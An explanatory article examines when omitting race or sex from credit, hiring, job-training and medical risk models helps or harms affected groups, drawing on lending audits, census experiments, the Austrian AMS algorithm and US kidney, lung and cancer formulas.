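| | Three years' experience | Five years' experience |
|---|---|---|
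| Women | 92% | 96% |
| Men | 85% | 92% |

If four fifths of past borrowers at each level of experience were men, a blind model predicts a repayment rate of 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 92 = 86.4 percent for everyone with three years' experience. The lender refuses them all, including the women, whose actual rate of 92 percent should have qualified them. The approved women all have five years' experience, and 96 percent of them repay, compared with 92 percent of the approved men. If the lender uses gender, it also accepts the women with three years' experience. If there are as many of them as women with five years' experience, 94 percent of approved women will repay, and the gap between women and men will narrow from four points to two.

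The example also shows the measure's weakness. After the correction the lender holds everyone to the same 88 percent standard, yet a gap of two points remains. This is inframarginality again, since positive predictive value is 100 percent minus the default rate among approved borrowers. A lender could even close the remaining gap by lending to women who are unlikely to repay. Kelley and colleagues' result shows that removing gender widened the gap, but not how much of the gap was unfair, and a ratio of 2.8 is hard to interpret without the size of the original gap. Smith School of Business' *AI Bias* reports a more informative figure from one of the simulations. When the lender could use gender, rejection rates for women fell by 30 to 50 percent, while those for men stayed constant.

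Kelley and colleagues also tried remedies for firms that may not use gender in their decisions. One was to rebalance the training data by removing some of the men or duplicating some of the women. In the example, equal numbers of each would raise the gender-blind prediction of repayment for applicants with three years' experience to 88.5 percent. The lender would then accept all these applicants, including the men, who have only an 85 percent chance of repaying. Rebalancing reduced discrimination in the simulation but also somewhat reduced accuracy or profit. It also helped to let developers consult gender when choosing the model's general settings, such as the number of inputs.

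The most effective remedy was to guess each applicant's gender from the other data and use the guess. A firm could train the guessing model in a country that allows lenders to collect gender data and apply it in one that does not. The guesses were up to 91 percent accurate. Using them cut discrimination by almost 70 percent and raised profit by 0.15 percent. In the United States, however, a lender that did this would be deliberately using a proxy for sex, which is disparate treatment.

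The blind model did badly even though its inputs revealed gender well. Kelley and colleagues trace the problem to earlier steps, in which developers construct and select inputs. Some inputs improve predictions only in combination with gender, so the selection procedure discards them when gender is left out. The researchers found less discrimination in machine-learning models than in logistic regression, the traditional method of credit scoring.

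When a lender infers gender from other data, the inference can hurt or help women. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) shows that a model could reconstruct borrowers' gender from inputs such as credit limits and repayment history. It concludes that such proxies reinforce discrimination, a common objection to blind lending. Proxies can do this if women's records make them look riskier than they are. But in Kelley and colleagues' simulation, women gained when the lender guessed their gender, because the lender could then see that they were safer borrowers than the rest of their file suggested.

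A project in the Dominican Republic went further and trained a separate credit model for women. MIT Technology Review reported preliminary results in 2019 for 20,000 people on low incomes, half of them women. Of the women, 93 percent qualified for more credit under a model trained only on women than under one trained on both sexes. The mixed model had apparently received gender too, so the comparison tests the effect of separate models more than the effect of leaving gender out. A larger loan also doesn't help a woman who can't repay it. J-PAL's *The Impact of a Women-Specific Credit Scoring Model* describes a trial designed to settle this by randomly granting or refusing credit to women whom only one of two models would accept. J-PAL still lists the results as forthcoming.

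### The Apple Card again

Coots and colleagues' argument about blind models also shows a limit to what the Apple Card investigation can prove. The New York State Department of Financial Services used regression analysis to compare women and men with equivalent credit characteristics. The more closely those characteristics matched the inputs to Goldman Sachs's model, the less the comparison could reveal about the model's errors. If the bank had overestimated the risk of lending to women in general, as the lending platform apparently did, women could have paid too much even though they were treated like men with the same credit file. The department published no repayment or profit figures by sex that would test this.

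The complaints themselves are even weaker evidence. Goldman Sachs raised two women's limits to match their husbands' within days of the first complaints on Twitter, which may have looked like an admission. But when a reporter for Fortune (2019) asked her husband to apply, his limit was $7,500 and hers was $20,000, although their credit scores were almost the same and neither had any debt.

The department also asked the bank to justify its decisions about the people who had complained. Each time, the bank could name lawful factors, such as missed payments or existing debt. Lenders that use language models may not be able to rely on the reasons those models produce. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four small open models on versions of real mortgage applications that placed the property in either a mostly White or a mostly minority neighbourhood. One model made almost the same decisions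 for both, but when it refused both versions, it gave more reasons, and different ones, for the minority neighbourhood. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably help and sometimes made the differences larger.

### Should a riskier group pay more?

Coots and colleagues call a price discriminatory if it differs between groups for reasons other than creditworthiness. By that standard, the platform discriminated against women, and a model that used sex to set prices would be fairer. The same standard also implies that Black borrowers should have paid more than they did.

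One can object that this penalizes reliable people for the defaults of others in their group. Horwich (2026), in *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, describes a second bias in VantageScore, opposite to the first. Among 25-year-olds who missed no payments before or after being scored, Black people scored on average more than 30 points lower than White people. So the score is too high for Black borrowers as a group but too low for those who always pay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's theorem implies that no score can remove both biases while the groups' default rates differ. Bakker and colleagues estimate that adding race would widen the average gap between Black and White scores from 100 points to about 130. Many of the people whose scores fell would never have missed a payment.

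The argument from accuracy also applies to much more than race. Bakker and colleagues found that among people with a score of 650, 54 percent of those from the poorest fifth of families fell seriously behind, compared with 43 percent of those from the richest fifth. The county where people grew up made a similar difference. A lender that wanted perfectly calibrated prices would have to ask applicants what their parents earned and where they went to school, and few people would call that fair. But a lender that underestimates risk does not help borrowers when it approves loans they then fail to repay.

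Sean Higgins, one of the researchers on the Dominican project, told MIT Technology Review that US law should let lenders use race and gender. Higgins argued that without the data, banks can't check their models for bias, and problems come to light only when customers complain on Twitter. Andrew Selbst, a law professor, was more cautious, warning that some lenders would use the attributes to discriminate in ways that are very hard to police.

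The case for using sex is stronger than the case for using race, at least on this platform's figures. Credit law set out to protect both women and Black borrowers, but more accurate prices would help women, at a small cost to men, and hurt Black borrowers. A lender could add sex to its model without adding race, although US law forbids using either.

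## When does leaving an attribute out make outcomes more equal?

Leaving out a sensitive attribute tends to help a group if a model that used the attribute would have lowered that group's scores. On the lending platform, women repaid more reliably than their other data predicted, so including sex would have raised their scores. In many other datasets, the disadvantaged group does worse than its other data would predict. For example, women earn less than men with the same education, so a model that uses sex to predict income scores women below otherwise identical men, while a model without it scores them the same.

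Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, make the strongest case for withholding the attribute in such situations. They accept that a model without the attribute can still discriminate through proxies, but they claim that removing it often brings the groups' decision rates much closer together with almost no loss of accuracy. They therefore measure fairness by the distance from demographic parity, and much of the disagreement about their results is about whether that is the right measure.

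### Why equally accurate models can disagree

Suppose an employer hires everyone with at least a 50 percent chance of doing a job well. Half of its 1,000 applicants are women, and 100 of the women have a 51 percent chance. Hiring those 100 should be the right decision in 51 cases, and rejecting them should be right in 49. Two models that disagree only about these 100 women therefore differ in accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points, but the share of women they select differs by 20 points. If the same women had a 90 percent chance, rejecting them would lower accuracy by 8 points.

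Researchers call this *model multiplicity*, and Höltgen and Oliver calculate its limit. They find the greatest possible disagreement with the most accurate model by reversing its decisions one by one, starting with the people whose chances are closest to 50 percent, until they use up the permitted loss of accuracy. The resulting change in the gap between two groups can't exceed the share of all decisions that changed, divided by the smaller group's share of the population. In the example, that is 10 percent divided by one half, or 20 percentage points.

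Multiplicity makes decisions harder to defend. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a loan applicant whom one model rejects and an equally accurate model would approve. Multiplicity also means that a developer who ignores fairness is unlikely to find the fairest model. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that a model picked at random from the accurate ones may be much more discriminatory than the least discriminatory of them. Where disparate-impact law applies, as in US employment, an equally accurate model with a smaller gap in outcomes between groups may count as the less discriminatory alternative the law calls for.

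Höltgen and Oliver offer blindness as a simple way to find such a model, but it may not be the best way. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends optimising for fairness explicitly, and Höltgen and Oliver did not compare blindness with methods that do so.

### How a fixed penalty grows near the cut-off

Even a well-calibrated model can turn a small difference in outcomes into a large difference in decisions. If everyone in group A has a 55 percent chance of success and everyone in group B has a 45 percent chance, a cut-off of 50 percent accepts all of group A and none of group B. Höltgen and Oliver argue that logistic regression, one of the most common methods for tabular data, is especially prone to this.

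Logistic regression adds up the weighted inputs to get a total, *z*, and converts it into a probability with an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The curve is steepest at *z* = 0, where the probability is 50 percent, and flattens towards both ends. If the inputs include sex, the model shifts every woman's total by the same amount. This shift changes a woman's probability more if she is near the middle of the curve than if she is near either end.

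Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 to two people who differ only in their group. Their totals are 2.94 and 2.20, so the group penalty is about 0.75. Someone in the penalised group with a probability of 0.50 has a total of 0. An otherwise identical person in the other group has a total of 0.75, which converts to a probability of 0.68. The same penalty therefore produces a gap of 5 percentage points near the top of the scale and 18 points at the cut-off, where it decides who is accepted.

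If the groups really differ by a constant amount on the scale of *z*, then 0.68 and 0.50 are the correct probabilities and the larger gap isn't a mistake. But the model fits a single number for the group difference to everybody at once, so it can be badly wrong for the people near the cut-off.

Höltgen and Oliver show this in US census data from New York. They trained models to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The models used only education, plus sex in the aware versions. They tried both logistic regression and *gradient-boosted decision trees*, a more flexible method that adds together many small sets of yes-or-no rules and can treat the sexes differently at each level of education.

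| | Men need | Women need | Men selected | Women selected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware logistic regression | Associate's degree | Master's degree | 47.7% | 21.2% | 70.0% |
| Blind logistic regression | Bachelor's degree | Bachelor's degree | 38.9% | 44.9% | 69.9% |
| Aware decision trees | Bachelor's degree | Master's degree | 38.9% | 21.2% | 70.3% |

The blind model requires a bachelor's degree of everyone, which adds 24 percent of the women and drops 9 percent of the men. Its accuracy barely changes because these people are close to the cut-off. The figures imply that just under half of the women with a bachelor's degree earned $50,000.

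The aware trees were the most accurate of the three models, and their gap between men and women was 18 points, compared with 27 for the aware logistic model. About a third of the logistic model's gap therefore came from its poor fit, and a developer could have removed that part without withholding sex from the model. The blind model selected more women than men because more of the women had degrees, although men are more likely to earn $50,000. Höltgen and Oliver count this as an improvement because the new gap is smaller than the old one. Someone who wanted accurate predictions for each sex would count it as a new error in the opposite direction.

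### The results on larger datasets

The New York example is artificial because it has only one input besides sex. Höltgen and Oliver therefore repeated the comparison on three full datasets. Two came from the US census and had between 1.4 and 3.2 million records each. The models trained on them predicted either income or whether a person had a job. The third dataset covered about 69,000 unemployed people in Switzerland, and the models predicted whether they would work for at least six of the next 24 months. Höltgen and Oliver removed sex or race from the US data and gender or citizenship from the Swiss data.

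The blind models' accuracy was never more than 1 percent below that of the aware models, and was sometimes higher. Their gap in decision rates was 15 to 80 percent smaller. Removing race from the census data usually cut the gap by about 20 percent. Removing sex produced the largest reductions, around 80 percent, with logistic regression on the income data and with decision trees on the employment data. The effect therefore isn't limited to logistic regression, and the census files are large enough that small samples are unlikely to explain it.

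These percentages describe changes relative to the original gap, so a large percentage can represent a small number of people. They also don't show when a gap changes direction. In the employment data, slightly more of the men had jobs, but logistic regression selected more women than men. Still, sex evidently added very little accuracy once the models had the other inputs. Switching from logistic regression to decision trees raised accuracy on the income data from 77 to 82 percent, far more than adding sex did with either method.

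### The Austrian job-seeker algorithm

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to use a model of this kind to decide who could attend expensive job-training courses. The model sorts unemployed people into three groups by their chances of finding work, and only the middle group, B, is eligible for the courses. The AMS assumed that people in group A would find work anyway and that people in group C, who have less than a 25 percent chance of working for six of the next 24 months, would benefit too little.

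The published version of the model is a logistic regression that subtracts 0.14 from every woman's total and a further amount if she has care obligations, which it doesn't count for men. It placed 5 percent of women and 3 percent of men in group C. Critics accused the AMS of reinforcing discrimination, while defenders replied that the model followed "the real chances on the labour market as far as possible". After legal and political disputes and several revisions, the AMS had still not put the model into use by 2025.

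Höltgen and Oliver could not get the Austrian data, so they rebuilt the test for group C with the Swiss records. They trained each type of model with and without gender and counted the people who would lose access to training:

| | Men in group C | Women in group C | Gap (before rounding) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, aware | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.7 points | 0.680 |
| Logistic regression, blind | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 0.680 |
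| Decision trees, aware | 3.9% | 8.3% | 4.4 points | 0.700 |
| Decision trees, blind | 4.5% | 6.1% | 1.6 points | 0.697 |

With decision trees, removing gender would let about a quarter of the women in group C keep their access to training, and the model would rank people almost as well as before. With logistic regression, the method closest to the Austrian one, the change is only half a percentage point.

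The result also seems unlikely to carry over to Austria. The gender penalty of 0.14 is small, lowering a prediction of 25 percent for a man to about 22.5 percent for a woman with the same other inputs. If the AMS deleted gender but kept care obligations, the penalty for care obligations would still apply only to women, and it might grow with retraining as it absorbed some of the effect of gender. The Swiss experiment doesn't test this because its inputs include nothing comparable.

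### When the records are wrong

So far we have assumed that the recorded outcomes are correct. If the data contain label bias, the case for leaving the attribute out is stronger, because a model that has the attribute learns the distortion for each group more exactly.

Suppose 60 percent of the applicants in each of two equally large groups would do a job well, but supervisors overlook a quarter of the successes in group B. The records then show a success rate of 60 percent in group A and 45 percent in group B. An aware model, which sees group membership, reproduces these figures, and an employer with a cut-off of 50 percent rejects everyone in group B. If no other input reveals group membership, a blind model predicts a 52.5 percent chance of success for everyone, and the employer accepts them all. The blind model fits the records less well, but its average squared error on the true chances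 is half that of the aware model.

Good proxies for group membership would undo this protection. Even without proxies, if group B made up more than two thirds of the applicants, the blind score would fall below 50 percent and the employer would reject everyone, including group A. This would happen because the blind score still includes the error in the records, spread over both groups.

Which model is more accurate also depends on how much of the recorded gap is real. In examples like this one, the blind prediction has the smaller squared error whenever the true gap is less than half the recorded gap, which here means below 7.5 points. If the true gap were the full 15 points, the aware model would be right and the blind one would be wrong about both groups. The records look the same in either case, so no test on them can show which model to use.

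Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this for any input, sensitive or not. A developer should leave an input out if, among people whose other inputs are the same, it goes with a higher recorded outcome but a lower true one, or the reverse. In their example, two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person probably committed fewer offences to build up the same record and so is less likely to offend again. But the police are more likely to arrest that person again, so a model that predicts arrests and is given the neighbourhood will raise the score of the person less likely to offend.

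Researchers tested this on the records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in one US county. Nobody knows who went on to offend, so they simulated it under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the area gave better predictions when people from heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than similar people elsewhere, and worse predictions when they were sufficiently more likely to offend. The developer therefore has to decide which assumption is plausible, as with medical records that understate some patients' needs. If the errors in the records are random and unrelated to any input, the theorem gives no reason to leave anything out, and more information generally helps.

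Corbett-Davies and Goel, who are critics of blindness, agree in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that label bias has no easy solution. They suggest choosing an outcome that people record more evenly, such as arrests for violent crime instead of arrests for minor drug offences. Where such an outcome exists, this is a better remedy than blindness because it corrects the error instead of only reducing it.

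### Should decision rates be equal?

In an expanded version of that work, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that equal decision rates are the wrong goal. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using race or sex if it helps, and then apply the same cut-off to everyone. In their main example, diabetes screening, a doctor following medical advice might test everyone whose risk is at least 1.5 percent, which would mean testing 81 percent of Asian Americans and 69 percent of White Americans. To test 75 percent of each group, the doctor would have to raise the cut-off to 2.2 percent for Asian Americans and lower it to 1 percent for White Americans. This would harm people in both groups, because some Asian Americans at real risk would miss a test they needed and some White Americans would have a test they were better off without.

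Equal hiring rates can also hide poor selection within a group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) describes a hypothetical minority whose most talented members study different subjects from the most talented people in the majority. An employer who doesn't know this may pool the two groups and look for the subject that talented majority applicants study. The employer may then hire the same share of each group but miss the minority's best candidates.

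These are good objections to equalising rates regardless of the consequences. They apply less to Höltgen and Oliver, who prefer a smaller gap only when accuracy stays about the same. In that case, the gap shrinks mostly because decisions change for people near the cut-off, for whom either decision has almost the same expected benefit. The diabetes example also favours the critics, because a health service can test everyone who would benefit. Places on a training course or at a university are limited, and the people who allocate them may value equal access for its own sake. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that several other fairness rules almost always lead to admissions policies that are worse on every goal, but they acknowledge that this result does not extend to demographic parity.

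Their analysis does raise a different problem for blindness, which is that an institution can equalize rates with the least loss by ranking people accurately within each group and giving the groups different cut-offs, and a blind institution can't do this. Blindness is a cruder way to reach the same goal. Its main advantage is that the institution avoids openly applying different standards to different groups, which the law often forbids.

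### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict with the studies in which blindness did harm arises because the studies measured different things. By Höltgen and Oliver's standard, leaving race out of the lending model was a success, because adding it would have lowered approvals for Black borrowers, even though the blind model misjudged their risk. The COMPAS score, which doesn't use gender, does poorly by the standard of calibration. In Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that about 55 percent of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with 65 percent of men. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, so a judge who relied on the score would have treated women too harshly. A model that used gender would have helped women here, as it would have in lending.

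The cut-off also matters, because plain accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, which suits a cut-off of 50 percent. Accuracy is nearly useless for diabetes screening, where a model that labelled everyone healthy would be right about 90 percent of the time. A loss of accuracy below 1 percent is therefore reassuring in Höltgen and Oliver's census experiments, but it would provide little information about a blind model in medicine or any other setting where one kind of error is much worse than the other.

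The remaining disagreement is about whether a true difference in base rates should affect decisions. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) advises checking whether the groups' base rates differ before relying on demographic parity. That is sensible if the records are accurate, but accurate records can still reflect unfair treatment. Austrian women may have had worse chances of finding work, partly because some employers preferred men. A model that used sex would then be accurate, and the AMS would be refusing women training because employers were likely to discriminate against them. A landlord checking whether a tenant can pay the rent has a better excuse for using an accurate prediction of income, even if the labour market that determined that income was unfair.

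The AMS should predict how much a course would improve a person's chance of finding work, not the chance itself, even if it could estimate that chance accurately. Höltgen and Oliver point out that people at medium risk do not necessarily benefit the most. If the women in group C would gain more from training than the men in group B, the AMS should admit the women whether or not its model uses gender.

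## What happened when race was taken out of medical predictions?

For decades, several formulas that US doctors use every day included the patient's race. Hospitals and laboratories began to remove it around 2020, so researchers can study the effects on real patients as well as on test data. Removing race helped Black patients who were waiting for a kidney, but leaving it out of bowel cancer predictions tends to make Black patients' risk look lower than it is. The results differ because including race made Black patients look healthier in the kidney formula, while in the cancer models it makes them look more at risk.

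### Kidney function

Measuring kidney function directly takes hours, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys filter out of the blood. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or *eGFR*, and a lower number means weaker kidneys. *Evaluating the impact of donor eGFR and HLA-DR mismatch on graft survival* gives both the 2009 equation and its race-free replacement from 2021. For patients whose creatinine, C, is above a reference level κ (0.7 mg/dL for women and 0.9 for men), the two equations are:

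2009: eGFR = 141 × (C/κ)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 if female × 1.159 if Black

2021: eGFR = 142 × (C/κ)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 if female

The old equation raised every Black patient's estimate by 16 percent. Black people have higher creatinine on average, and *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that the adjustment was based on the conjecture that they have more muscle.

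For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.7 mg/dL, the 2009 equation gives an eGFR of 21 if he is Black and 18 if he is not, while the 2021 equation gives 19 either way. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that patients in the United States can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR has fallen to about 20. Under the 2009 equation, a Black man could therefore join the queue later than a non-Black man of the same age with the same blood test result.

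A neural network can recognise race from an X-ray, but creatinine, age and sex reveal little about it, so the new equation has no good proxies to work with. Its developers also did more than delete the race term. They refitted the whole equation, and Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared the results with direct measurements of kidney function:

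| Equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Removing race from the estimates replaced one error with another of the same size in the opposite direction for Black patients, and increased the error for everyone else. The best argument for the change is that the two errors have different consequences. An estimate that is too high can delay a diagnosis or a transplant, while one that is too low may lead to extra check-ups or too low a dose of a drug. Inker and colleagues expected the 2021 equation to increase diagnoses of chronic kidney disease among Black adults and to reduce them or leave them unchanged among others.

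Researchers disagree about how much accuracy the equations lost when race was removed. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* contrasts the modest errors found by Inker's group with the larger ones found by Hsu's group, which persisted even after accounting for other influences on creatinine. Both groups favour testing for a protein called cystatin C instead, because equations based on it are about equally accurate whatever the patient's race. Combining the two tests works better than creatinine alone and leaves smaller differences between Black and other patients, according to *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*. Lenders barred from using race hope to find a similar input for their own predictions.

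### The transplant waiting list

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplant waiting lists, barred race-based estimates of kidney function (eGFR) on July 27, 2022. In January 2023, it began requiring hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old equation had delayed. According to SRTR, the national transplant registry, the hospital had to document a date when the patient's eGFR was above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or below without it. The patient's waiting time then started from that date. Good Morning America reported on a woman whose start date moved from April 2019 to 2015.

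Khazanchi, Fleishman and colleagues (2026) studied the effect on 181,314 transplant candidates, 56,344 of them Black. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time, or more than 51,000 years in total. Among Black candidates, transplants rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy took effect. Because donated kidneys are scarce, other patients may have received fewer, but any loss was too small to detect. Transplant rates then declined slowly, at the same pace in both groups.

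The correction did not reach everyone it could have helped. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital. Of these, 109 were credited with extra waiting time, while 104 were not because their old laboratory records were missing. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* also notes that some hospitals made the corrections more consistently than others.

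The policy behind the transplant figures used race, though people often cite them as a success for race-free medicine. Only Black patients could claim extra waiting time, and a hospital that kept no record of race could not have identified them. The study measures the benefit of compensating people for the old equation. It provides much less evidence about patients who joined the list after 2022, when the new equation already applied to everyone.

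### Lung function

A *spirometer* measures how much air a person can blow out and how fast. Software compares the results with those expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and until recently it usually used race as well. The expected values for African Americans were 10 to 15 percent lower than those for White people, according to *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*.

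Suppose the software expects 4 litres from a White patient and 3.5 from a Black patient of the same age, sex and height, and each blows out 3 litres. The White patient reaches 75 percent of the expected amount and the Black patient 86 percent. A clinic that investigates anyone below 80 percent would investigate only the White patient.

A race-specific value for lung function can correctly describe the average healthy member of a group and still be a poor standard. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* argues that childhood pollution and poor nutrition explain the racial difference in lung function more plausibly than innate traits. If so, comparing Black patients only with one another makes some of the damage look normal. Race-specific equations also don't seem to predict illness better. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea*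 found that they gave no advantage in predicting breathlessness or lung damage on CT scans in two groups of smokers.

Switching to race-neutral equations has large effects on diagnosis. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that the switch increased the number of Black people with signs of restricted lungs by nearly 40 percent. *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao, He and colleagues, 2024) projected that, in the US population, one broad category of impairment would become 141 percent more common among Black people and 69 percent less common among White people. Annual disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for White veterans. In this analysis, too, the old and new equations predicted symptoms and deaths about equally well.

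More diagnoses can harm some patients. Diao and colleagues estimated that the new equations could change whether 2.28 million people qualify for certain jobs. A Black applicant to a fire service might now fail a lung test they would have passed before. A worse result can also raise insurance premiums or change a cancer patient's chemotherapy. White patients face fewer barriers to such jobs but are also less likely to receive treatment or compensation.

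### Who gets missed in cancer screening

In several cancer models, including race raises the estimated risk of Black patients, so removing it can cost them care.

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients in southern California who had undergone surgery for bowel cancer. They trained models with and without race and ethnicity to predict whether the cancer would return within three years. Doctors could use such predictions to decide who needs close follow-up. Khor and colleagues set the cut-off at only a 5 percent risk, because missing a recurrence is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test.

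| | Cancer returned within three years | Recurrences missed, blind model | Recurrences missed, aware model | False alarms, blind model | False alarms, aware model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9.5% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 13.8% | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 13.0% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 12.5% | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |
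| All patients | 11.2% | 7.2% | 7.3% | 68.2% | 69.9% |

The false-alarm columns give the share of patients without a recurrence whom the model put above the cut-off. Both models had an overall AUC of 0.75, but the race-blind model was poorly calibrated for Black patients, overstating risk for those at low risk and understating it for those at high risk. Adding race largely corrected this. Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race may lead to worse care for minority patients.

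Their table supports a more qualified conclusion. Adding race changed whose recurrences the model missed without reducing the total number missed. The percentages imply about ten more misses among White patients and about nine fewer among everyone else. With numbers this small, chance could explain much of the change in any one group. Adding race also widened the gap in false alarm rates between the best and worst groups from 6 points to 18.

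More elaborate models, including a separate one for each group, did worse overall than the simple model that included race, probably because some groups had too few patients to train on.

*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* found a similar shift between groups in a model that helps decide how often women need screening. Without race and ethnicity, the model flagged fewer of the Black and Hispanic women who would develop advanced cancer, but more of the Asian and White women who would. It was also no longer well calibrated for every group.

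### When the same record means different things

A model that isn't given race can make errors because hospitals record some patients' histories less completely than others'. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) examined this problem in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, using family history of bowel cancer, which normally signals a higher risk. A blank in the record suggests a lower risk only if someone asked about family history and the patient knew the answer.

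Zink and colleagues used data on 77,836 adults from the south-eastern United States. Black participants developed bowel cancer slightly more often than White participants, but a smaller share of them reported a family history of it (5.9 percent against 8.4 percent) and a larger share said they didn't know (7.2 percent against 4.4 percent). A reported family history was associated with 1.74 times the odds of developing the cancer within ten years among White participants, but made no measurable difference among Black participants.

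Zink and colleagues' race-blind model multiplied the odds by 1.26 for anyone with a reported family history, which was too little for White participants and too much for Black participants. When they added race and let the weight of family history differ by race, the multiplier became 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants. The race-aware model also gave Black participants without a known family history 1.38 times the odds of similar White participants. As a result, Black people made up 74 percent of the higher-risk half of the sample, up from 66 percent under the race-blind model.

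This is the pooling problem from the hiring simulation, caused here by poor records. Zink and colleagues did not check anyone's answers against their relatives' medical files, but inferred that the records were poor from how badly they predicted cancer. The pattern persisted when the researchers accounted for education, income and insurance. But the higher share of Black people in the high-risk half doesn't measure the effect of faulty family histories alone, because the aware model also captured other reasons for their higher cancer rate, such as less access to screening.

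Better family histories would fix the problem more completely than adding race. A model that includes race can learn that a blank family history is less informative for Black patients on average, but it can't identify which of them have a relative who had cancer.

### A blind model with the wrong target

One of the best-known cases of racial bias in medicine involved a program whose developers had left race out, and adding it would not have fixed the bias. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied this commercial program, which helps hospitals choose patients for extra support, such as more attention from nurses. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than White patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same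 help.

The program predicted the cost of each patient's care, which its developers treated as a measure of need. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, largely because they had less access to care. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* reports that, as a result, some Black people appeared ineligible for help despite being in worse health.

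Using cost to stand for need had introduced label bias. The program predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, so comparing its predictions with actual costs would have revealed little. Adding race could have made those predictions slightly more accurate, but any change to a Black patient's score would probably have lowered it, since Black patients had lower costs than equally ill White patients.

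Obermeyer and colleagues instead changed what the model predicted. When they trained a model to predict the number of active chronic conditions, Black patients made up 27 percent of the highest-risk group, compared with 14 percent for a model trained to predict cost. They then worked with the program's manufacturer on a model that predicted a combination of health and cost. It reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients who had the same score, by 84 percent.

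The new target isn't perfect, because doctors can record a chronic condition only after diagnosing it. Zink and colleagues point out that medical records can understate illness in people with limited access to care. Still, the number of illnesses a patient has is much closer to what the hospitals wanted to know than the cost of the patient's care.

### When a more accurate prediction changes nothing

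Even where race makes a prediction more accurate, patients benefit only if the added accuracy leads to a better decision. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk*. Two of them, Coots and Goel, also worked on the lending audit that found a blind model mispriced loans.

Khor's cut-off of 5 percent illustrates the argument. Suppose that including race raises a patient's estimated risk from 12 to 16 percent. The new estimate may be far more accurate, but the patient gets close follow-up either way. For another patient, race raises the estimate from 4.5 to 5.5 percent, which changes the decision but gains the patient only a little. A cut-off of 5 percent implies that follow-up is worth its burdens if it catches at least 50 recurrences per 1,000 patients. At a risk of 5.5 percent it would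 catch 55, so the net gain is worth only five caught recurrences per 1,000 patients.

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues applied this reasoning to heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Leaving out race made the predictions substantially miscalibrated, but at least 95 percent of people would have received the same decision with or without it. Most of the others were close to the cut-off, so the overall benefit of including race was small. The researchers assumed that the predictions that included race were accurate, which if anything favours using it.

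Khor and colleagues' own figures fit this argument. They calculated each model's *net benefit*, which counts the recurrences the model catches and subtracts a small penalty for each false alarm. On a scale where a perfect model scores 100, the blind model scored 65.4 and the aware model 64.6. The blind model did slightly better for White and Black patients, and the aware model did slightly better for Hispanic and Asian patients. For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely would have done better than using either model. The aware model's better calibration evidently did little to improve decisions at that cut-off.

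Removing race from the kidney equation had only a minimal effect on who could take diabetes drugs and at what dose, according to *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*, which examined 300 Black patients and 10,000 simulated ones.

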